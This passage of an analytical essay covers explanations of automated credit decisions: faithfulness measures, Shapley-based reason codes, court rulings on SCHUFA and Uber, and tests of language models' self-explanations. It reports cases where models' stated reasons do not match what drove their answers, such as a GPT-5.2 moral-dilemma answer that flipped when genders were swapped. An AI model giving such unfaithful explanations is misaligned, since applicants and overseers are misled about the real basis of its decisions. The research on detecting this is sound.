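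They argue that an explanation must make a definite statement before it can be judged accurate, and explanations often don't. The list "missed payment; many recent inquiries" could mean that the refusal depended on these two facts, or that they were enough to cause it. In the loan illustration, the first statement is true, because without them the applicant would have scored −4 and got the loan. The second is false, because someone with a missed payment and many inquiries but no other problem scores −2.5 and gets the loan. None of the pairs in the table is enough for a refusal. Comprehensiveness tests whether the refusal depended on the listed facts, and sufficiency tests whether those facts were enough to cause it.

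Measurement error can't fully explain why the measures disagree, because they disagree even on the loan model, which has no hidden parts and for which every figure in the table is exact. But error is a real problem in much practical work. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes the measures as proxies, which researchers need because nobody can observe a model's decision-making directly, and treats their validation as an open problem. For example, resetting features one by one can produce files unlike any in the model's training data, such as one with money overdue but no overdue accounts, and the model's scores for such files may mean little. Better methods could reduce such errors.

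A disagreement about the concept is harder to rule out. Someone could hold that a faithful explanation has to describe the calculation inside the model, and that matching its responses isn't enough. Two models could give every possible file the same score through different calculations, and no test that looks only at scores would tell them apart. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many researchers assume such models reason in the same way. Shanklin and colleagues mention the internal view as a possible rival, but their functional allows only measures that rely on scores, so it isn't surprising that all eight share a standard of accuracy. They claim only that their conclusion holds for feature attributions and lists of features. A standard based on scores is probably enough for a refusal notice, since two models that score every file alike also respond alike to any correction an applicant might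 make.

Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), but they looked elsewhere for the missing part. They studied text classifiers with two components. A selector picks some of the words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives nothing else. Yet the selector could make the decision itself and signal it through its choice of words, for example by picking words near the start of the text for one answer and near the end for the other.

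Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess a system's decision from the positions of the words it had selected, with the words themselves hidden. The classifier guessed one system's decisions correctly 69% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41% of the time on news articles with four topics, where chance is 25%. They note that this doesn't prove the system's predictor relied on these positions. But readers who see highlighted words assume that the meaning of the words mattered, and the design doesn't guarantee that it did.

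Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore judge an explanation by what people take it to mean, whereas Shanklin and colleagues would judge it by the rules and purposes of the setting. These standards can conflict. If a regulator defined a list of reasons as a ranking of each factor's share in the decision, but most applicants read it as a list of things to fix, a lender could comply and still mislead them.

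### The duty to name what the lender scored

American law contains something close to a faithfulness requirement. The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B requires that a lender's reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that relies on a credit score may cite only factors in that score, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A lender that counted the age of the applicant's car has to say so, even if the applicant doesn't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. Lender B's letter would break the rule twice, because it cites a missed payment that the lender hadn't scored and omits the district.

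The commentary also covers decisions made in stages. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score covered the same factors. If her score falls in a grey area and the officer refuses her after a review, the reasons must come from both stages. The lender must give its own reasons even when it also discloses the key factors behind a credit score, as another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires.

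These rules require considerable faithfulness but very little intelligibility. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB has withdrawn separate guidance on complex algorithms, but the commentary applies to any scoring system.

The commentary doesn't define "principal", however. When each feature adds its own points, a lender can simply rank the features by points. Ranking is harder when features interact, as with the 4 joint points for a short history and high utilisation.

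### How Shapley values pick the reasons

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the Wells Fargo procedure for choosing reasons, which can handle interactions. The procedure uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint venture among its members.

The lender starts with the file of a reference applicant whom it would approve. It switches the features to the refused applicant's values one at a time and records how much each switch adds to the score. The result can depend on the order, so the lender repeats this for every possible order and averages. The features with the largest averages become the reasons in the notice. As a formula, the share of feature *k* is

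φₖ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*K* − |*S*| − 1)! / *K*! ] × [ *s*(*S* and *k*) − *s*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that doesn't include *k*. *K* is the total number of features, |*S*| is the number in *S*, and *s*(*S*) is the score of a file that has the refused applicant's values for the features in *S* and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *k*.

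Four features can be switched in 24 different orders. Switching short history adds 4 points in the 12 orders where it comes after high utilisation and nothing in the 12 where it comes before, so its share is the average, 2 points. High utilisation also gets 2 by the same reasoning. The missed payment always adds 3 points and the inquiries always add 2.5, so those are their shares.

The method works for any model because the lender only has to score mixed files. A model with *K* features requires 2^*K* of them, which is 16 for the loan example and about a million for a model with twenty features.

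Nair and colleagues tested it on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features and a neural network that refused anyone whose risk of default was above 25%. For one applicant with a 29% risk, the age of the oldest credit account made up 59.5% of the difference from the reference, and inquiries in the past year 31%. For another with an 86% risk, three separate measures of overdue payments accounted for 31%, 29% and 17%, and credit age for 27%. A notice listing these four reasons would have described overdue payments three times. The researchers therefore group closely correlated features and give each group a single share. For the second applicant, overdue payments then account for 76% and credit age for 30%, while balances have a small negative share because they counted in the applicant's favour. Grouping also reduces the number of unrealistic mixed files.

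### A notice that misses the easiest correction

A lender that applied this method to the loan illustration and gave two reasons would name the missed payment (3 points) and the inquiries (2.5 points). This pair has the best sufficiency. The notice would be accurate, since both factors raised the score.

But correcting either one alone leaves the loan refused, at −1.5 or −1. Correcting her utilisation alone would get her the loan, at −2.5, yet the notice doesn't mention it. Shanklin and colleagues, who devised the example, point out that if the utilisation figure were wrong, she would have no reason to check it. The method splits the 4 joint points equally between the two features, although correcting either feature would remove all 4.

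Ranking features by how far the score falls when the lender resets each one alone would put high utilisation and short history first, with 4 points each, but Shanklin and colleagues show that this rule fails in other cases. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad for an applicant. Resetting one leaves the penalty in place because of the other, so the rule attributes none of the penalty to either.

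Shanklin and colleagues also prove that the Shapley ranking is one particular choice of comparisons, assessment and aggregation. It compares the applicant's file with versions in which the lender has reset each possible group of factors in turn. A notice ranks higher when the fall in score from resetting each group more closely matches the share of the notice's reasons in that group. With four factors, each comparison that resets one or three of them counts twice as much as each that resets two. The mathematical justification for these weights is that they divide the total fall in score among the factors without counting any effect twice. Regulation B doesn't require such a division, because a notice names factors without stating how much each contributed. The purpose of helping applicants find errors counts against dividing the total this way. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender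 needs a further argument for using the ranking, but they don't offer a rule to replace it.

In this illustration the lender could easily avoid the problem by listing all four reasons, since the commentary discourages only longer lists. It could also treat history and utilisation as one factor, "short credit history combined with high card use", which would get 4 points and come first. Nair and colleagues group features because they are correlated rather than because they interact, so their procedure doesn't lead a lender to do this. With dozens of features, the lender has to leave some out, and a joint effect can drop off the list in the same way.

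### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

The shares also depend on the reference applicant. Nair and colleagues say their method works with any reference in the approved range. They report that lenders often pick one with nearly ideal values, and they use a favourable one in their own example. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off. A notice should explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, and an applicant learns more about where she fell short from a comparison with someone who only just passed. One of the two methods in the CFPB's commentary also compares her with applicants who only just passed.

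In the loan illustration, changing the reference to one of the approved files nearest the cut-off changes the reasons in the notice. These files all score −2.5. Each has a missed payment and many inquiries, but lacks the short history, the high utilisation or both. Compared with any of them, the refused applicant's missed payment and inquiries get a share of zero, and her history and utilisation account for all 4 points of difference. The lender would therefore give the two reasons that the earlier notice left out, even though the model, applicant and method are the same.

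Sudjianto, one of the Wells Fargo researchers behind the Shapley method, and Burakov measured how often this kind of choice changes the main reason for a refusal. In each of five runs on simulated credit files, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 approved applicants just inside the cut-off, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the refused applicant. Switching between the two methods changed the main reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing the lender's model with the true risk formula, which they had written themselves, changed it for 7%.

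The most extreme case was an applicant who had one seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her available card credit. Compared with the random group, the overdue account explained the entire gap in score and her card debt explained none of it. Everyone in the similar group also had late payments but used much less of their credit, so her card debt became the main reason for the gap.

The data are simulated, so the figure for a real lender could be higher or lower. But both comparison groups came from just inside the cut-off, so a regulator who adopted the benchmark that Shanklin and colleagues recommend would still leave lenders free to choose between the two groups.

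### What the recipient must already know

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still tell the recipient nothing new, as when a lender cites a score of 1.5 to an applicant who has already seen it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) turns this observation into a test for whole families of explanations.

The recipient begins with some background knowledge about the model, which the paper represents as a set of all the models it could be. When she learns her own result, she can rule out every model that would have given a different one. The models that remain form the set F(predict). When she receives the explanation, she can also rule out those that would have led to a different explanation, which leaves F(explain). The explanation is informative if

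Pr( F(explain) on *S* ⊊ F(predict) on *S* ) > 0

*S* is a random sample of other files, and "F on *S*" means all the patterns of results that the models in the set could give for that sample. The symbol ⊊ means that the set on the left is contained in the set on the right and is smaller. The condition requires some chance that the explanation narrows down how the model would treat other files. This is easy to satisfy, because a restriction on files almost identical to the recipient's own would be enough.

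Günther and colleagues prove that several popular methods fail even this test when the recipient knows little about the model. One is SHAP, a version of the Shapley method that replaces the single reference applicant with an average over the population. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, a SHAP explanation is uninformative. The shares depend only on the overall average and on the scores of files that match the applicant's in at least one feature. A deep enough tree can give any other file in the sample any score, by isolating that file in a tiny region, without changing the applicant's shares. The explanation becomes informative once the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth, because that also limits the number of regions.

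The same holds for explanations that describe how steeply the score changes around the applicant's file. They are informative only if the recipient knows that this steepness can't change too abruptly. Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

Counterfactual explanations do better when the lender guarantees that it has found the closest file with a different outcome. The recipient then learns that every closer file would also have led to a refusal, which is informative however complex the model is. But the search methods that lenders use in practice don't come with this guarantee. Without it, the recipient learns only the result for one altered file.

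A lender might write, "We would have approved you with two recent inquiries instead of six." If its model is unconstrained, the applicant can't conclude that one inquiry would also have been acceptable. She can if the lender adds that extra inquiries never reduce the estimated risk in its model. Nair and colleagues recommend building credit models with constraints of this kind, and imposed them on six of their ten features, including inquiries. A lender that followed their advice could truthfully include that statement about inquiries in its letters.

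The test is strict in counting only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. An applicant who assumes that lenders mostly use sensible models will often be right, and can reasonably treat an explanation as evidence of what would probably happen. Günther and colleagues leave that weaker kind of inference to future work. Their results cover only data in tables, not language models, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still help developers look for faults.

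Within those limits, rewording an uninformative explanation can't add the information it lacks. This gives some support to Douglas's view that lenders should use only models people can understand directly, but a lender could still use a complex model if its behaviour stays within some limit and the lender tells the applicant what that limit is.

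## Explaining a process that has many steps and changes

Measures of faithfulness compare an explanation with one model's response to one file, but few refusals depend on that response alone. A credit agency may calculate the score, the lender may set the cut-off, and a loan officer may be able to overrule the result. Any of them may have changed their part of the process by the time the applicant asks why. An explanation can describe the agency's model accurately and still misdescribe the decision, so a standard for explanations has to specify which parts of the process the lender must describe.

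### When another company calculates the score

The German credit agency SCHUFA sells banks and other companies scores that predict whether a consumer will repay. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerns a woman, OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

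If that last argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ information about the logic of a decision, because it hadn't made one. The lender might have owed her that information but didn't have it, because it had received only the score. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which was hearing her case, noticed this gap and asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

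The judges read "decision" in Article 22 of the GDPR broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. They relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low to show that a score affects people significantly. If the score had counted only as preparation for a decision, companies could have avoided the article by dividing the work between them.

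The ruling created a duty to explain, and it also meant that SCHUFA needed permission to produce such scores at all. Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions unless a contract, a law or the person's consent permits them. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German statute on scoring was a sufficient legal basis.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, questions whether a score is as clearly a decision as the judges thought, and notes how much they relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks do. Whether a score counts as a decision may therefore depend on the bank. Suppose one bank refuses everyone below a certain score, while another passes low scores to a loan officer who often approves them anyway. SCHUFA's calculation would be an automated decision about the first bank's customers but perhaps not about the second's, although SCHUFA did the same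 thing for both. An applicant would struggle to prove which kind of bank she had dealt with, since the evidence is in the bank's records of other people's applications.

OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, where it led in late 2025 to the order that SCHUFA explain her score individually. According to the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, the court required the regional data protection authority to act against SCHUFA but let the authority choose how. OQ had complained to that authority in October 2018. SCHUFA argued during the proceedings that it had already erased the disputed score, so it may now have to explain a calculation from more than seven years ago without having kept the result.

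### Neither company has the whole explanation

The Court of Justice was concerned about lenders that don't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency, in turn, doesn't know which scores the lender accepts. Suppose that in the loan illustration a credit agency runs the model and the lender only sets the cut-off. The agency can work out that low card utilisation would have lowered the applicant's score from 1.5 to −2.5, but not whether the lender would then have approved the loan. The lender knows that it approves anyone at −2 or below, but not what would have changed her score. Neither could write "If your card utilisation had been low, we would have approved the loan" without asking the other.

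The SCHUFA ruling gives the applicant a claim to the agency's half of the explanation, and the consumer credit directive entitles her to ask the lender how the processing affected its decision. She could still end up with two explanations that don't fit together, for example if the agency explains a score in points and the lender has converted it into a band from A to E. The lender is best placed to prevent this because it chose the agency and can require it by contract to send the main reasons with each score, whereas the applicant has no contract with the agency and no influence over it. A sensible rule would make the lender responsible for one complete explanation and the agency responsible for the accuracy of its part.

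Many decisions involve a longer chain than this. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* lists several parties that may each hold part of the evidence: the company that uses a system, its software supplier, the cloud provider and the provider of the underlying model. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but less often record which version of the model was used, what instructions and documents it received, or what thresholds and later processing shaped the result. Without those records, a company that has to explain a decision can only run the case again and hope the system still behaves as it did.

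### Whether a person took part

Human review is also a step in the process, and the parties can disagree about whether it took place. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives two grounds: Uber's systems automatically blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and Uber didn't tell drivers enough about this. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The French authority, the CNIL, worked with the Dutch one on the case and describes a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process" in *Automated decisions* (2026).

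Uber disputes this and has appealed. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. Uber also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. But the Dutch authority found that a computer sometimes deactivated drivers permanently because of low ratings. By Uber's count, 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

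Both accounts of the temporary suspensions could be true, because they may describe different moments. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (PPC Land, 2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, as saying the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". Someone who reviews an account after the system has blocked it may restore it, but they had no part in blocking it, and the driver has lost income in the meantime. A company that writes "Our staff review suspensions" should therefore say when they do so, because the sentence would be true but misleading if nobody looks at a case until the driver complains.

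Permanent deactivations are different, because Uber and the authority disagree about who made the decision. Only records can settle this, such as records of who opened the file, what they saw and whether they could have decided otherwise. Even a recorded review may count for little, because the European authorities' guidelines, which Rijo quotes, require human involvement to be "not a token review". A reviewer who approves every recommendation within seconds does not affect anyone's result, even if the company's flow chart includes the review as a step. The share of recommendations that reviewers overrule would be useful evidence, though a low share might also mean that the system is usually right.

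"Your average rating fell below our minimum" could be an accurate account of Uber's rule, but Uber has no record of why most passengers gave the ratings they did. If some passengers give low ratings out of prejudice, a driver couldn't tell that from any explanation of what the software did. Uber can still say how many ratings it counted and over what period, and an audit could compare ratings across groups of drivers.

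### Advice that expires

Suppose the lender in the loan illustration refuses the applicant in March and tells her that low card utilisation would have led to approval. She pays down her card and applies again in September, now with a score of −2.5. But in June the lender moved its cut-off from −2 to −3, which lowered the highest risk it accepts from about 12% to about 5%, so it refuses her again.

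The March letter was a true explanation of the March decision, and it still is. Only the prediction that she reasonably drew from it has failed. Some of the other changes she could have made would have survived the new cut-off:

| Change to the file | Score | With a cut-off of −2 | With a cut-off of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | −2.5 | Approve | Refuse |
| Long history | −2.5 | Approve | Refuse |
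| No missed payment and few recent inquiries | −4 | Approve | Approve |
| Low utilisation and no missed payment | −5.5 | Approve | Approve |

Retraining the model can have the same effect. If the lender retrains it on newer records and a missed payment now adds 3.6 points instead of 3, the applicant with low utilisation scores −1.9 and is refused even under the old cut-off.

Wachter and colleagues proposed searching for the closest counterfactual, but this search tends to find files that only just pass. An update is therefore more likely to overturn the advice that is easiest to follow.

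A simple model shows how much the margin matters. Let *m* be the number of points by which the altered file passes. Suppose that updates shift its score relative to the cut-off by a random amount that follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The chance that the advice fails is then

P(fail) = Φ(−*m* / σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With σ at 1 point, low utilisation passes by half a point and fails 31% of the time. Removing both the missed payment and the inquiries passes by 2 points and fails about 2% of the time. If σ is only half a point, the figures are 16% and close to zero.

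Real updates are less regular. A lender that expects a recession tightens its rules for everyone at once, so the average shift isn't zero, and the shift comes just when many people are trying to repair their credit. But a lender could easily measure its own failure rate, and a regulator could ask for it. The lender could take last year's letters, make the recommended change to each applicant's file, run the altered files through this year's model and cut-off, and count the refusals.

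Sometimes a company replaces the whole model. SCHUFA used more than 250 criteria to produce six scores for different industries, according to Blasek (2025). Blasek also reports SCHUFA's claim that it began moving towards transparency in 2022, before the Court of Justice ruled. PwC Legal describes a new score with 12 factors, including the age of the oldest credit account, the number of credit cards and the number of recent credit enquiries. Twelve factors are much easier to explain, but someone whom a bank refused under an old industry score can't learn why from the new list, and advice about the discarded criteria no longer helps her.

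### Dates, versions and promises

An explanation should at least include the date of the decision. A lender can write "On 3 March, low card utilisation would have led to approval" with no extra effort, and the reader will know that the statement is about March.

An applicant can do nothing with a version number such as "model 4.2", but an authority or court could use it to run her file again. They can do this only if the lender has kept that version, along with its cut-off and settings. A lender that rents a language model may be unable to keep the version it used, because suppliers update and replace the models they host.

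Delay makes the problem worse. Organisations have a month to answer a request for an explanation, and two more if the case is complex, according to PPC Land's account of draft guidance from the Dutch authority, *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). A lender that retrains its model every month could therefore have replaced it three times before it sends the letter. If its staff produce the explanation with the current model and the −3 cut-off, they will tell the applicant that low utilisation wouldn't have been enough. That is false of the decision she asked about, and the law requires an account of the procedure "actually applied". The lender can avoid this by producing and storing the explanation when it makes the decision. It should still keep the old model for a while, since nobody can check the stored explanation without it.

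A promise would go further. The lender could commit itself to approving the loan if the applicant makes the stated change within six months and nothing else in her file gets worse. The cost is possible to estimate. A lender that sets its cut-off purely for profit would choose −3 if it loses about 20 times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. An applicant at −2.5 has a 7.6% risk of default. For each unit of profit on a good loan, approving her yields on average

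0.924 × 1 − 0.076 × 20.1 ≈ −0.6

So each promise that the lender honours after tightening its rules costs it about three-fifths of the profit on one good loan. It could afford this for a few applicants, but might struggle in a recession. It could protect itself by giving only safe advice, such as telling applicants to remove both the missed payment and the inquiries, which is more than most of them need to do.

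A duty to explain a past decision doesn't include a duty to lend later, so the law shouldn't require the promise in every letter. The case for requiring it is stronger when the lender phrases the explanation as advice, as in "Lower your card balance to qualify". The applicant spends money because of that sentence, and only the lender controls whether it stays true. A lender that writes it should honour it for a stated period or say plainly that it won't. A warning that the rules "may" change isn't much help. The Dutch draft cites an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for explanations. "We will apply these rules to applications until 30 September" is clear and gives the applicant a deadline.

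### Testing a language model's self-explanations

When a lender uses a language model, all these difficulties can occur together. The recommendation depends on the lender's instructions and any documents the software adds to the file, and the supplier may change the model at any time. The model can also write a fluent explanation of its recommendation, which a busy lender may be tempted to send to the applicant.

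The Dutch draft treats a language model's self-explanation as invalid under the GDPR because the model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. In its example, a model asked for the square root of 9 answers 3 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9. The arithmetic is a good reason to accept the answer, but it doesn't describe how the model arrived at it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, looked for evidence that self-explanations nevertheless contain information about the model. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will treat similar cases. Their test has four steps:

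1. A language model receives a case, such as a patient's details, and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the original case and answer and predicts the answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The original model answers the similar case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

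The result is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the share of predictions that were wrong without the explanation, so the NSG is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the NSG is 6/20, or 30%. A value of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction right, and a negative value means it makes predictions worse.

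The loan illustration shows how an explanation can have a negative NSG. Suppose a language model recommends refusal in exactly the cases where the scoring rule would, and explains the applicant's refusal by the missed payment and the recent inquiries. One or two of the applicant's four features can be reset in ten ways. An observer who sees no explanation, and guesses that one reset will still lead to refusal but two will lead to approval, gets eight of the ten right. Another observer reads the explanation and takes it to mean that the refusal needed both facts. She predicts refusal only when both remain, and gets five right. The NSG is (0.5 − 0.8) / 0.2 = −1.5, even though the explanation mentions only facts that raised the score. If she were given the scoring rule and the cut-off, the NSG would be 1.

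Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Outside the moral dilemmas, both cases were records from the dataset, because inserting random words or artificially changing details can produce cases that make no sense. Five predictor models made the predictions.

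Every model's explanations improved accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The NSG ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the mistaken predictions. The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw the model's written reasoning instead of the explanation meant for users. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that a model has some access to information about itself that an outsider lacks. That is plausible, but a model might also explain its answer well without inspecting itself, because it makes the same associations when it writes the explanation as when it decides.

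The researchers call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors see it and still get a similar case wrong. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models in the published breakdown. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

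Most of the failures don't seem to come from hidden preferences like the one about gender that this example suggests. In the income predictions, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two cases differed in education, and about 1.25 times as likely when they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had no clear effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts. Some of the failures may also be due to chance, since each model answered each case only once and a language model's answers can vary from run to run.

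### What a prediction test can miss

Earlier researchers, including Turpin and colleagues in 2023, looked directly for failures in models' explanations. They planted something in the prompt that should not matter, checked that it changed the model's answer, and searched the written reasoning for any mention of it. If the reasoning gives other grounds instead, it has left out what drove the answer. Mayne and colleagues object that such additions change better models' answers less often, so the test finds fewer failures whether or not explanations have improved.

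The objection is fair if the aim is to compare models over time. But the older tests can find influences that the NSG can't. The NSG's cases differ in a few listed features, such as age or occupation, so none of its 7,000 pairs would reveal whether a model's recommendation depended on the order of the documents in the prompt or the spelling in an applicant's covering note. An explanation could therefore score well on the NSG without mentioning the influence that an applicant would most want to contest.

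The results also become outdated quickly. The newest models tested are about a year old, and their makers have since released stronger ones. A lender shouldn't assume that a stronger model explains its decisions better. Explanations improved with size among the Qwen models, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the commercial models.

Their findings still count against the strongest form of the Dutch draft's reasoning, since a model that couldn't describe its own behaviour at all wouldn't help anyone predict it. But the draft's conclusion holds up better, because an applicant has a right to an explanation of her own refusal, and an average improvement across thousands of cases doesn't assure her that her explanation is accurate.

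A lender can test a model's explanation of its own recommendation by changing details in the applicant's file and running the model again. Suppose the model recommends refusing a loan and its stated reason is a missed payment. The lender runs the real file ten times and gets nine recommendations to refuse. It gets eight in ten runs without the missed payment, and one in ten runs with low card utilisation. The missed payment evidently made little difference by itself, so the lender should write to the applicant about her card utilisation. These extra runs cost very little, but they must use the same model version, instructions and documents as the original decision, which companies often fail to record.

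### Which steps belong in the explanation

The Court of Justice has ruled that a detailed description of every step is not a sufficient explanation. But explaining only the model can also fail to explain the decision. According to PwC Legal, SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score for someone with an unresolved payment problem. Even a complete account of how the 12 factors work would not explain that person's outcome, because a rule stopped the process before the model ran.

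The Dutch draft takes a middle position. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) reports that the draft treats "logic" mainly as the relationship between a person's data and the decision. On request, an organisation would have to disclose the weight of each factor in the person's own case, the steps the algorithm took, and intermediate results such as scores or categories. This works well for a score followed by a cut-off. But if a decision passes through a dozen software services, an organisation that took "the steps" literally would produce much the same list that the Court rejected.

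Woodward's what-if test, which earlier picked out the features that explain a result, can also pick out the steps. The lender asks of each step whether a different result there would have changed the outcome for this applicant. If the agency runs the model and the lender sets the cut-off, the answers might look like this:

| Step | Who controls it | Could a different result have changed the outcome? | What the applicant needs to know |
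|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the file | Agency | Yes, for example if the utilisation figure is wrong | The entries that counted |
| Calculating the score | Agency | Yes | How those entries combined, including the joint effect of history and utilisation |
| Converting the score to the lender's format | Software supplier | No, as long as the conversion was correct | Nothing |
| Applying the cut-off | Lender | Yes, but only with a far more generous cut-off | The cut-off on that date, and how far she was from it |
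| Review by a loan officer | Lender | Yes, but no review took place | That nobody reviewed the decision |

The last row is easy to forget because a list of what the system did wouldn't include a review that never happened. But the applicant can see from that row that asking for a human review would be worthwhile.

Testing one step at a time can fail in the same way as testing one feature at a time. If a separate fraud check had also flagged the applicant, neither a better score nor passing the fraud check would have got her the loan on its own, so the test would wrongly drop both steps from the explanation. The lender also has to try changing steps together, at least where the process can refuse somebody in more than one way.

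Each remaining step needs only enough detail to answer the applicant's what-if questions correctly. "Your credit score was too low" accurately describes the cut-off step, but it is also true of models that would respond quite differently if she paid down her card. It is therefore not detailed enough for her, however carefully the lender describes the other steps.

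## Honest simplification and misleading truth

A lender that knows exactly what led to a refusal still has to choose what to tell the applicant, and can do so in good or bad faith. An honest explainer says what they believe to be accurate and doesn't select or phrase it to mislead. Honesty therefore depends on the explainer's beliefs and intentions, while faithfulness depends on how accurately the explanation describes the model, so an explanation can have either one without the other.

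Suppose a programming error swaps two entries in the lender's list of standard reasons, so the applicant's letter cites her length of employment instead of her recent inquiries. Nobody at the lender has noticed. The lender is honest, but the explanation is unfaithful, and the applicant may waste a year trying to fix the wrong thing. D&B's contradictory answer to CK may have been a similar mistake rather than an attempt to deceive her.

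The opposite case is an accurate explanation that the lender chose in order to mislead. Lender B, which counts the applicant's district, gave her a score of 0. A short history together with high card utilisation added 4 points, and the district added another 4. Its original letter cited facts the model hadn't used. Suppose its lawyers now insist that everything it writes must be true of the model. It still has a choice:

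| What Lender B could write | Her score after the change | What she could object to |
|---|---|---|
| "With low card utilisation, you would have got the loan." | −4 | An error in the figure |
| "With a long credit history, you would have got the loan." | −4 | A gap in the record |
| "In another district, you would have got the loan." | −4 | The use of her district at all |

All three sentences are true. Each describes a change to one feature that would get her under the cut-off of −2 by the same margin, so faithfulness is no reason to prefer one over another. Lender B is being dishonest if it picks card utilisation because she is unlikely to challenge it. Another lender could send the same sentence in good faith, because paying down a card is usually the quickest of the three changes.

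The applicant can't see the motive behind an explanation, and a court would find it hard to prove. The person who signs the letter may be sincere, even though a manager took "district" off the list of permitted reasons years ago. It makes more sense to ask whether whoever chose the permitted reasons was honest. Ignorance isn't always an excuse. A lender that forwards a language model's self-explanation without testing it may not know that the explanation is false, but it has no good grounds for believing it.

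### Whether a simplified explanation must be wrong

Any explanation that an applicant can read leaves something out. If omissions made an explanation false, a lender with a complex model could never explain a decision honestly.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". By an explanation, Rudin means a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. The argument goes like this:

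1. If the simple model matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box.
2. A simple model that can't replace the black box must therefore misrepresent it in some cases.
3. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the recipient can't tell which.
4. She therefore can't trust the explanation, or the black box either.

The point about replacement holds for a simple model that stands in for the whole black box, but not for every statement about a single decision. The lender in the original loan illustration can run the applicant's file through its own model and write, "With low card utilisation, you would have scored −2.5." This statement is incomplete, since it doesn't come close to reproducing the model, but it is exactly true.

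The 90% figure is also a poor guide to how many explanations are wrong. The two models might disagree only on applicants very unlike this one, which the lender can check by comparing them on her file and similar files. But two models can also produce the same result for different reasons, as Rudin's own main example shows. The American justice system uses a proprietary tool called COMPAS to predict whether people will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A simple model could then predict the scores well but misrepresent how COMPAS calculates them.

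Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. This would make lenders' letters more honest with almost no downside. A simple model can support the statement "We usually refuse people with files like yours", but not "We refused you because of your age".

### What the gas law gets away with

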